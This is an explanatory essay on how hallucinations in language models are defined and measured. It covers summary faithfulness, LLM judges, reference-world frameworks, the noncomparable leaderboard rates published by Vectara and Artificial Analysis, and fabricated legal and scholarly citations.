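Whether summaries are checked against their source or against outside knowledge may affect whether people or language models score higher. Earlier studies had found models' summaries more factually consistent than people's, typically after checking them against the source alone. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used four automated methods that check each claim against outside knowledge, and the human summaries scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. The paper attributes this to people more often adding context deliberately,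 while models more often make things up as they write. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they measure how many claims are supported, not whether the writer added them deliberately.

*HALoGEN* (2025), a study of hallucinations across several tasks, keeps to the strict view and counts unfaithful statements in summaries as hallucinations even when they are correct. According to Ji and colleagues, most of the literature treats additions to the source with caution because they can't be checked against it.

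This reason for banning unsupported additions is stronger when more of them are false. A reader who has only the article can't tell which of "Cardiff" and "Waverley" is true, so a rule that allows the true one would in practice allow the false one too. At the rates in the 2020 study, allowing additions would have let in roughly nine false ones for every true one, so a ban was plainly sensible. At the rates Cao and colleagues found, it would have let in about one false addition for every true one. If models keep getting better at recalling facts, this argument for the strict rule will weaken further.

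Readers take a summary as a report of what a particular document contains, so a true addition can mislead them no matter how often the model is right. Suppose a model summarizes a referral letter and writes that the patient has no known allergies. The letter doesn't mention allergies, but the patient happens to have none. The addition is true, yet the doctor who reads it will think a colleague asked about allergies. Similarly, adding a correct detail from elsewhere to a summary of a witness statement or a contract misrepresents what the witness said or what the parties agreed.

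News readers mostly want to know what happened, so penalizing a summary for giving Juncker's title seems pedantic. The strict rule is right for records that people consult to find out what they say. In either case, an evaluator can keep the standard definition and count true and false additions separately, as Cao and colleagues did. A single hallucination rate combines the two, and by that measure the BBC's journalists would score about the same as the models of 2020.

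### Two formulas for grading answers

The strict rule is much harder to defend when the model never received the text used to grade its answer. This is usually the case in tests of general knowledge, where the model sees only the question and the grader sees both the question and a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues studied what happens when such a test is meant to measure truth but the grader in effect checks whether the reference answer supports the model's answer. They do not object to faithfulness as a standard for summaries.

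Beside the faithfulness formula they set a second one, for factual correctness, in which R is again the reference answer:

y_fact(a, R) = **1**[∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", verifiable(c) means that the claim is a specific detail, such as a name, date or number, and true(c) means that the annotators judged it correct. So under this formula, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the reference answer contradicts, or a specific detail that is false. We can compare the two formulas using a question from the study, which asks what city the River Yarra flows through and has the reference answer "Melbourne".

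| Answer | Faithfulness formula | Factual-correctness formula |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |
| I am not sure | 0 | 0 |

The formulas disagree only about the second answer, which is correct and adds something true. Both pass a refusal. The factual-correctness formula also passes some vague statements that are wrong, as long as they contain no false detail and don't contradict the reference answer.

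The second formula still relies on the reference answer being right, because the annotators consulted outside sources only when the reference answer did not settle the matter. If a dataset gave 2001 as the year Google was founded, the correct answer, "1998", would fail for contradicting the reference, while "2001" would pass for being faithful to it.

### What the model judges did

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from three datasets. One consists of trivia, one of questions that require combining several facts, and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, for a total of 900 answers. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, agreeing with the first on 90.3 percent. The first annotator found hallucinations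 in 38 percent of Gemma's answers, 45 percent of Llama's and 51 percent of Mistral's.

Seven language models then acted as judges and labelled the same answers. Under a faithfulness instruction, a judge had to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support, without using outside knowledge. Under a correctness instruction, it had to flag only contradictions and false details. It was explicitly reminded that a claim does not contradict the reference answer just because it is missing from it.

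Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, the annotator found hallucinations in 153 of Mistral's 300 answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, under the faithfulness instruction, flagged 297. They agreed on 156 answers (52 percent). Labels assigned randomly at the same rates would match 51 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.52 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.02. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on the answers they both labelled.

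Each range below covers the answers of the three small models:

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness instruction | Kappa, correctness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

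GPT-5.4's judgments changed the most. It flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted under the faithfulness instruction, but only 76 under the correctness instruction. However, the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47, out of 401. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed little. It wrongly flagged 84 accepted answers under the faithfulness instruction and 54 under the correctness instruction.

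GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the faithfulness instruction quite literally, flagging unsupported claims and ignoring outside knowledge, so this doesn't make it the worse judge. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have let true additions pass despite the instruction, which happened to match what the annotator was measuring. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two differed, and they had no human labels for faithfulness, so their data cannot show which model followed the faithfulness instruction better.

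Llama-3-8B was the exception. Under the correctness instruction, its agreement fell for two of the three sets of answers, and it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. It had passed a check on six simple made-up cases but did not apply the rule reliably to real answers.

The correctness instruction differed from the faithfulness instruction in more than its criterion. It was also longer and laid out the decision as a series of yes-or-no questions, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the correctness instruction and a structured version of the faithfulness instruction, and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 for the short faithfulness instruction and 0.31 for the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness instructions. The criterion therefore accounted for nearly all of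 the difference for GPT-5-mini. The same is likely true for GPT-5.4, but they did not run this test on it.

### Strict entailment and the effect of extra detail

An entailment classifier came closest to applying the faithfulness formula as written. Valjakka and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that the reference answer entailed the model's answer, and counted anything below 50 percent as a hallucination. Unsurprisingly, it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted, since a reference answer like "Melbourne" can't entail a full sentence about the capital of Victoria. Kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05, so the classifier's labels were almost useless for telling whether an answer was correct. Even with the threshold tuned to fit the human labels as well as possible, kappa reached only 0.22 to 0.40.

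To test whether extra detail was to blame, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core by deleting words, without adding, changing or reordering any. People then checked the shortened answers and threw out two that had lost or changed the point. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16.

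Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9 percent) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 percent). After the cut, 45 answers went from flagged to accepted, and only 4 went from accepted to flagged. One of the 45 was the sentence about Melbourne and Victoria. Another correctly named Jimmy Carter as the former president known for supporting Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, and then described his volunteering.

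Some of the deleted material was padding rather than factual detail, such as a model's remarks about being a helpful AI. So the experiment shows that extra material caused over half of the false alarms, but not that true facts alone did. GPT-5-mini still flagged 32 of the shortened answers, so something other than the deleted material must have caused those flags.

### Limits of the study and older benchmarks

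Valjakka and colleagues tested only English questions with short reference answers, and three relatively small models generated the responses. The main results depend on one annotator's labels, and nobody recorded how often that annotator needed outside sources. A response with one wrong date also gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them in the dataset about misconceptions. GPT-5.4's kappa under the correctness instruction was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones. Length seems to matter more than truncation, since the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of the shortest answers and 18 to 19 percent of the longest complete ones. Agreement could well be lower on ordinary chatbot replies, which are typically longer than any of these answers.

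The findings also affect how to read published tests of hallucination detectors, programs meant to predict whether an answer is wrong. Many of these tests label each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues include the sentence-length tests by Farquhar and colleagues in this group, because GPT-4 judged only whether an answer in those tests meant the same as the expected one. Other researchers used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 or 0.5. In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, the thresholds that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07. Shorter answers would justify a higher threshold, but for answers as long as these, a threshold of 0.3 would label many correct ones as hallucinations, and a detector that flagged them would be scored as right.

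## What serves as the source when a model answers from memory

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't give it a document to answer from. The question can't serve as the source, because even a correct answer contains information that isn't in the question. To apply the standard definition to answers from memory, researchers need to use something else as the source.

### Four possible substitutes

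*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about the latest Summer Olympics to show how much depends on the choice of source. In the example, a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks the question after the Paris Games of 2024. "Tokyo, in 2021" was the correct answer when the training data ended, while "Cape Town" was wrong even then because the city has never hosted the Games.

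| Answer | Checked against the world in late 2024 | Checked against training data up to September 2023 | Checked against the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, in 2021 | False | Supported | Unsupported |
| Cape Town | False | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Paris, in 2024 | True | Supported only as a plan | Unsupported |

World knowledge is the substitute for a source document that comes closest to what the user wants. But using it removes the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, because an answer is then faithful exactly when it is true. Evaluators also have no complete written record of the world, so in practice they check answers against an encyclopedia or a list of reference answers.

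The word "provided" fits training data better, because the model received it. But the model can't look anything up in it while answering, and the text contains errors, jokes and pages that contradict each other.

The user's instructions are a poor source of facts. "Answer in one sentence" is neither true nor false, so it can't support a claim, although a model can disobey it. Prompts sometimes contain claims, but these may be wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. Freedonia is an imaginary country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, so a model that stayed faithful to this user would repeat the user's mistake.

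Checking an answer against the earlier conversation can show that a chatbot has contradicted itself, which Ji and colleagues already counted as a possible intrinsic hallucination. This check doesn't help with the first answer, which has no earlier answers to contradict, and it misses an error that the chatbot repeats throughout the conversation.

### Separate labels for factuality and faithfulness

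In a 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues kept several of these sources and gave them different labels. As Bang and colleagues describe the scheme, a "factuality hallucination" departs from "verifiable real-world facts" by contradicting them or fabricating something. A "faithfulness hallucination" departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the output's own logic. In another 2023 survey, Zhang and colleagues used three labels, for conflicts with the input, the context, and the facts.

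When a question is asked without a source document, the split by Huang and colleagues classifies the answers "Tokyo" and "Cape Town" both as factuality hallucinations, without having to assume that a document was present.

It works less well when the document is wrong. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" would be a faithfulness hallucination and "Mars" a factuality hallucination. The two labels describe the errors well, but an evaluator still needs a rule for whether the document or the facts take priority. As with the text that misdates Google, that depends on what the user wanted to know.

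Bang and colleagues object that the scheme conflates hallucination with a lack of knowledge. The two need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while a model with access to a search engine has more facts to work with. This is a good reason to count the two problems separately, but a weaker reason to stop calling one of them "hallucination". Huang and colleagues could reply that their labels already separate unfaithful answers from false ones. But the labels don't separate outdated answers from invented ones, since "Tokyo" and "Cape Town" both count as factuality hallucinations.

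### Training data as the source

Bang and colleagues limit hallucination to output that departs from what the model had access to in training or in the prompt. Their co-author Ziwei Ji led the survey that gave the standard definition, and they present their categories as a continuation of it. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is "not consistent with the training data" and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the prompt.

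The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted slightly. Bang and colleagues count content that the input does not support as intrinsic hallucination, whereas Ji and colleagues called it extrinsic. A reader who compares rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from before and after 2025 has to check which definition each rate is based on.

On this definition, "Tokyo" is not a hallucination, because the world changed after training ended. A controversial statement is not a hallucination either if the training data contains some evidence for it. Support from any part of the training data is enough, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is wrong but not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, as a test of factuality. They also found that some of its reference answers were wrong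 and that its questions had ended up in models' training data.

The phrase "not consistent with" must mean something like "not supported by". Another example from Bang and colleagues is a model that describes the unusual novels on sale at Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that doesn't exist. The description is consistent with the training data in the ordinary sense, since no training text denies that there is such a shop, but they call it an extrinsic hallucination because the shop is absent from the data. However, a model can give a correct answer that no training text contains, such as the product of two long numbers, so an evaluator has to decide how much inference from the training data to allow.

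A bigger difficulty is that outsiders usually can't check a model's answer against its training data, because the leading developers don't publish it. Even a developer who searched the data for a claim would have to recognize paraphrases and facts that follow only from several documents together. Bang and colleagues work around this by generating questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In one of their tests the model gives short facts, and in another it writes longer passages. They generate new questions for each evaluation, so a model can't have memorized them. An ideal model should answer the short questions without refusing, since the answers were in its training data.

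Wikipedia is good evidence that the training data supports a claim, but it can't show that the training data doesn't support one. Suppose a model gives a date that conflicts with Wikipedia because it learned the date from a local newspaper. By the definition in *HalluLens*, the model has not hallucinated, but an evaluator who has only Wikipedia will conclude that it has. So for facts that haven't changed, checking answers against Wikipedia instead of the training data is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test of factuality.

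A third test avoids most of this problem by using questions about things that do not exist, like the Hong Kong bookstore. A good model should decline to describe them. If nobody has ever opened a shop of that name, the training data probably has no page describing it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to see the data, and only has to check that no real shop has the invented name.

*HALoGEN*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, handles the same problem in a different order. It first identifies hallucinations by comparing claims with outside sources, then sorts them by whether the wrong fact was in the training text. This order seems more practical because an evaluator can establish that an answer is wrong without knowing where it came from.

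The exemption for changed facts is useful to developers because they need to give the model newer information to fix outdated answers, but make it more restrained to fix invented ones. The exemption is less useful to someone who asks a chatbot whether a medicine is still on sale. If the manufacturer withdrew it last month, a confident "yes" is just as misleading whether or not it was true when the model was trained.

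### A reference world that the evaluator has to state

Liu and colleagues (December 2025, revised June 2026) ask the evaluator to specify what counts as true, what the model can see of it, and which information takes priority in a conflict. The source can therefore differ from case to case.

They write what counts as true as a "reference world model":

W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is a set of rules for which combinations of state and history are allowed. This is a broad notion. W can be a news article, a database, a computer game or the known facts about the real world. For an input x, the view V(W, x) is the part of W that the model can see, and the conflict policy P determines what happens when pieces of information disagree. A truth function then assigns one of three values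 to each claim c:

T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}, given W and P

Finally, if C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if ∃ c ∈ C(y) : T(x, c) = false

This is the rule they applied to the TechCorp summary, with the world and the policy now spelled out.

Their Sherlock Holmes example shows how these choices change the verdict. Here are the results for the model's reply that Holmes is fictional, and for the address in the passage, under three choices of world and policy:

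| What counts as true | "221B Baker Street" | "He is fictional and has no real address" |
|---|---|---|
| The passage, which overrides outside knowledge | True | False, so a hallucination |
| The real world, which overrides the passage | False, so a hallucination | True |
| The world of the Holmes stories | True | False, so a hallucination |

With this framework, the specialists who disagreed about the reply can see that they agree about what the model wrote and what is true of Holmes, and disagree only about which information should take priority. The framework doesn't settle who is right, which depends on what the user wanted. Most people who ask where Holmes lives probably want "221B Baker Street", and would not call that answer a hallucination just because Holmes is fictional.

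Liu and colleagues use the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature as an example of a question answered from memory. A model replies that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of the novels is accurate, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. The view is empty because the model is given only the question, but W still exists in the form of the official prize records.

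The example also shows that the view has little to do with the verdict. V does not appear in the final condition, so a model that could not have known the winner hallucinates just as much as one that had the announcement in its prompt. Likewise, in the Olympics example, "Tokyo" is a hallucination if W is the world of late 2024 but not if W is the world of September 2023. The framework can reproduce either the everyday verdict or the one in *HalluLens*, as long as the evaluator specifies a date for W. Whether it is fair to hold a model to today's date is a separate question.

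Liu and colleagues concede that open questions have no complete reference world. They recommend using a bounded, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that an evaluator then judges whether an answer agrees with that reference, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Such a reference resembles the "provided source content" of the standard definition, except that the evaluator has it and the model may never have seen it.

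Researchers can judge answers more reliably in artificial worlds such as chess, where a program can track the position of every piece and determine which moves are legal. The program can generate any number of questions, show the model the board alone or with the full list of moves, and label the answers without human help. If a model claims that White can take Black's queen in one move when a pawn blocks the capture, the claim is false. Such tests are cheap and exact, but a model's errors about a chessboard may be a poor guide to its errors in medicine or law.

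### Whether false claims are enough

Liu and colleagues say that their definition subsumes earlier ones. This is hard to show for unsupported claims, which Maynez and colleagues and Ji and colleagues counted as hallucinations whether or not they were true.

In the Freedonia example, the model has retrieved a document explaining that the country is fictional and has no capital. It replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the two claims about Freedstadt as false, but they mark the population claim as unknown because the document gives no figure. On its own, the population claim would count as a hallucination under the strict formula but not under their rule, like TechCorp's founding date. Liu and colleagues also advise evaluators not to treat a claim as a hallucination merely because nobody can evaluate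 it. Taken as written, their rule is therefore narrower than the one it is supposed to include.

An evaluator can close most of the gap by assuming that the source is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in the TechCorp example. A claim about an event missing from the source then counts as false.

Negative claims remain a problem. The referral letter doesn't mention allergies, and a summary of it says the patient has none. If the letter is complete, the summary is true. But the letter alone doesn't entail the claim, so under the strict formula the claim is unsupported unless the evaluator assumes the letter is complete. "Unsupported" is the better verdict, because the summary would mislead the doctor who reads it.

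To match the strict formula exactly, the truth function would have to return "false" for every claim that the source doesn't entail. For the referral letter, "the patient has allergies" and "the patient has no allergies" would then both be false. Contradictory claims can't both be false in the usual sense, so "false" would just mean "unsupported". The framework allows this because it leaves the choice of truth function open, but it then includes the older definition only by changing what "false" means.

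For answers from memory, the assumption of completeness is unreasonable. No encyclopedia lists every true fact, and an evaluator who treated Wikipedia as complete would have to reject true statements about nearly every small shop and private person. Without the assumption, an evaluator who checks the description of Storyhouse against Wikipedia must mark it as unknown, and it passes. Bang and colleagues use that description as a clear example of extrinsic hallucination, and most users would agree. An evaluator who follows Liu and colleagues can catch it only by establishing that the shop does not exist, which takes more work than noticing that nothing supports the claim.

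The framework is more convincing as a checklist than as a single definition. Liu and colleagues ask what it means to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The answer depends on which reference the evaluator used, what the model saw and how the evaluator resolved conflicts. The same questions apply to the rates that testing companies publish.

### Published rates with and without a document

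Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, tests each model by supplying more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asking for a summary of each. The prompt includes "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. If a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarized.

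When Vectara introduced this version of the test in November 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, was at 13.6 percent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four. The rates were much higher than on Vectara's previous test, but that test used fewer and easier articles, so the increase doesn't show that models had become worse at summarizing.

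The detector adds further uncertainty. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes Vectara's work on these tests and acknowledges that current detection methods have limitations. Vectara describes hallucination as generating "factually incorrect information", although its prompt forbids outside knowledge and its test measures faithfulness to the article.

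Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests answers from memory, and has results for the models of late 2026. It consists of 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which each model answers once, without tools. Declan Jackson and colleagues, who introduced the original version in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), wanted to discourage guessing, because most tests give a wrong answer and a refusal the same score of zero. Their net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a refusal costs nothing. They define the hallucination rate separately:

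hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67). The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12 percent of questions incorrectly. Since it failed to answer 21 percent correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57 percent (12 divided by 21), or between 51 and 63 percent allowing for rounding. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reports is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent.

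A small model can do so well because refusals lower the rate. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100 percent. A second model that answers 10 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and refuses the other 80, has a rate of 11 percent, although it gave as many wrong answers as the first.

A similar change happened on a smaller scale between two versions of Claude on the original questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), correct answers rose from 65.4 percent with Fable 5 to 67.2 percent with Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Despite that nine-point rise, wrong answers increased only from about 22 to about 24 per 100 questions, and the net scores were level. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which refuses less often than Mythos 5 and gives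 more correct and more incorrect answers.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The two companies' tests differ at nearly every step:

| | Vectara | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An article in the prompt | A reference answer that the model does not see |
| What counts as a hallucination | A summary that scores below 0.5 | An incorrect answer |
| The rate is a share of | All summaries produced | All questions not answered correctly |
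| Refusals | Left out | Included in the denominator, so they lower the rate |

The figures of 13.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 57 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 do not show that Claude hallucinates four times as often. Even for Claude alone, the figure depends on the denominator. The same wrong answers make up 57 percent of the questions it did not get right, 12 percent of all questions, or about 13 percent of the questions it tried to answer, ignoring partial answers. The last figure leaves out refusals, as Vectara does, and happens to be close to Gemini's.

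The tests would not be comparable even with the same denominator, because a summary can fail on any of its many claims, while a factual question usually asks for only one. Tests also differ in how they treat refusals. In Artificial Analysis's test of questions about medical records, an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record. A refusal fails because it is incomplete, but an unsupported claim could pass if nothing in the record contradicts it.

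Recall also has opposite effects on scores in the two tests. A model that adds a correct fact from memory to a summary breaks Vectara's rules and may score worse. In *AA-Omniscience*, a model can score points only by recalling correct facts. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model can therefore become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less factually accurate.

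## How the definition applies to fabricated references

A citation names something to check, such as a paper, book or court case, whereas most answers from memory leave the reader to find a source to check them against. British immigration judges announced a change to one of their claim forms in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a decision about an adviser and a law firm that had cited false cases ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant). A lawyer who signs the form now has to confirm that every case cited exists, that a reader can find it with the citation provided, and that it supports the point of law. A model's reference can fail on any of these points, and a model can also alter a correct reference from a document the user supplied.

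### Four failures and what counts as their source

One of the judges had been unable to find four of the cases in a law firm's written arguments. As far as the judge could tell, the tribunal had reported no case called *OE (Nigeria)* in 2010, and the number given for it belonged to no case at all. Another case, *Dzineku-Liggison*, was real, and the judge had decided it. But the firm gave it a High Court number, although it came from the Upper Tribunal, and cited it for a ruling on fee waivers that it did not contain. Whoever or whatever wrote them, these errors show how the failures differ:

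| Failure | Example | Compared with the prompt | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | *OE (Nigeria)* | Usually unsupported, so extrinsic | The published record |
| The work exists, but its details are wrong | *Dzineku-Liggison* with a High Court number | Usually unsupported, so extrinsic | The work's entry in the record |
| The work exists, but does not say what the writer claims | *Dzineku-Liggison* on fee waivers | Usually unsupported, so extrinsic | The text of the work |
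| The writer altered a supplied reference | A model reformats a bibliography and changes 2019 to 2016 | Contradicted, so intrinsic | The supplied bibliography |

The standard definition applies without adjustment only to the altered bibliography, where the model was given a source. In the other three rows, as with any answer from memory, an evaluator usually can't tell from the prompt whether a citation is correct, and so has to check the published record or the cited work.

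It is easier to confirm from records that a work exists than that it doesn't, since databases can be incomplete. An identifying number that belongs to something else is stronger evidence than a missing title, because the record then contradicts the citation. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered a barrister's written argument about emergency housing that cited a case called *El Gendi*. The judges found no such case in the National Archives or anywhere else. The number attached to it was real, but it belonged to a case about a charity's business rates.

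When a model misreports a real work, the work itself can serve as the source. Nobody put it in the prompt, but the model picked it out by citing it, and a reader can compare the two texts as if checking a summary. As with a summary, the claim may be unfaithful and still be true. The barrister in the *Ayinde* case maintained, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, that the legal principles in the argument were sound and that other cases supported them. Even if that were right, it would leave the false claim that a court had stated them in *El Gendi*. (The High Court also found that the argument misstated the housing law, turning something councils "may" do into something they must do.)

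Whether a reference is treated as a non-existent work or a real one with wrong details depends on how close a match the evaluator requires. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Google's Bard chatbot gave five citations with real titles but the wrong authors. An evaluator who checks only titles would accept all five. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a study of papers at leading conferences, counts a reference as hallucinated if its author list is substantially wrong, so an evaluator using that rule would probably reject all five. Two audits of the same papers can therefore report quite different numbers of hallucinated references.

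### How a model assembles a citation

Bibliographies are among the most regular texts in a model's training data. A typical entry has surnames and initials, a year, a title made of the field's usual phrases, and a journal with volume and page numbers. If a particular reference appeared often in the training text, the topic and first surname largely determine the tokens that follow, and the model reproduces the reference correctly. If it appeared rarely or never, the model spreads its probability over names, phrases and journals that are common in the field. Each choice affects the next, so a cardiologist's name leads to a title about the heart and then to a cardiology journal. The parts therefore fit together, and nothing in the format shows which ones the model recalled and which it guessed.

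*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to this training objective, which favours plausible over accurate text. It also points to a later stage of training in which human ratings can penalize a model for answering "I don't know".

A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across. Its title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it listed the journal as *Nature*. Its DOI, the code that identifies a publication online, didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected AI. A model could have recalled the title imperfectly and attached it to a famous journal, or garbled a correct reference that somebody gave it to format. The citation would look the same in both cases, but it would contradict a supplied source only in the second.

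Made-up references also tend to name well-known researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the author names in references whose titles did not exist. These names were 22.2 percent less likely than those in real references to match any researcher in a related field. But the researchers they did match had published 68.8 percent more papers than those named in comparable real references. A model probably sees the names of prolific researchers more often in training. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors, so the preference may affect everything a model recommends, not just what it invents.

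Models are worse at imitating author lists. In many sciences the most senior author comes last, but Zhao and colleagues found this pattern 12 percentage points weaker in the hallucinated references. Fabricated citations also list fewer authors than real ones, with an average of 1.81 in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which covers 69,557 citations from ten models.

Models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge in different ways, so a citation is more likely to be correct if several models agree on it. In the same study, accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent when three or more models gave the same citation. Asking one model the same question repeatedly works on a similar principle. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, so checking for agreement probably discards many correct citations to obscure works, which are often the ones a researcher needs help finding.

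The ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* concludes that asking for citations causes models to fabricate them. This is partly true by definition, since a model that cites nothing can't cite anything false. But the result suggests that a user who demands twenty references is likely to get about twenty, even if the model can't recall that many.

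### A controlled test with GPT-4o

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, to write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations. The model wrote a general review and a review of digital treatments for each of three mental disorders, listed here from most to least researched: depression, binge eating disorder, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance). Linardon and colleagues then searched for every citation in Google Scholar and several other databases, and checked the relevant journal issue for any they couldn't find.

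| | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 4 | 17 | 14 | 35 |
| Exists, with errors | 23 | 17 | 24 | 64 |
| Exists, fully accurate | 41 | 26 | 10 | 77 |
| All citations | 68 | 60 | 48 | 176 |

About 20 percent of the citations were to works that do not exist. The paper's abstract describes nearly two-thirds of all citations as fabricated or inaccurate, but the counts add up to 99 of 176, or 56 percent.

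Wrong DOIs were the most common error in citations to real works. GPT-4o also supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 non-existent works. Of those DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so readers can't rely on a working link without checking which article it opens.

Fabrication was much rarer for depression, at 6 percent, than for the other two disorders, at 28 and 29 percent. We would expect this if a model reproduces references it has seen often and guesses at the rest. The effect of a narrower topic is less clear. For binge eating disorder, the model fabricated 46 percent of citations in the review of digital treatments and 17 percent in the general review, but for body dysmorphic disorder the rate was higher in the general review. Each of these figures comes from a single response. A bad guess early in a response may also affect later ones. The study's statistical tests treat citations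 as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the differences.

The study checked bibliographic details but not whether the real works supported what GPT-4o wrote about them, so some of the 77 accurate citations may still misreport their sources. GPT-4o is also an old model, and one model's hallucination rate is a poor guide to another's. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science and found that between 14 and 95 percent of their citations were hallucinated, depending on the model.

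### What search tools change

A search tool puts real bibliographic records into the model's prompt, so the model can copy a reference instead of recalling it. If the model changes a year or an author, the error is now intrinsic because it contradicts a provided source, and ordinary software can find it by comparing the reference with the record.

Search does less to prevent misreported content. A model can find a real paper, copy its details correctly and cite it for a claim it doesn't make. Zhao and colleagues consider this failure more common than non-existent references and harder to detect, because someone has to read the paper and judge what it supports.

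A search tool also helps only if the model uses what it finds. In the Upper Tribunal's other case, an immigration adviser had cited a non-existent case called *Horleston*, which he or she thought had most likely come from the "AI Mode" of a Google search. The tribunal then asked Google's AI about *Horleston*. It described the case as concerning fairness and asylum applications, and named different panels of judges depending on how the question was worded. All the named judges had plausibly been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

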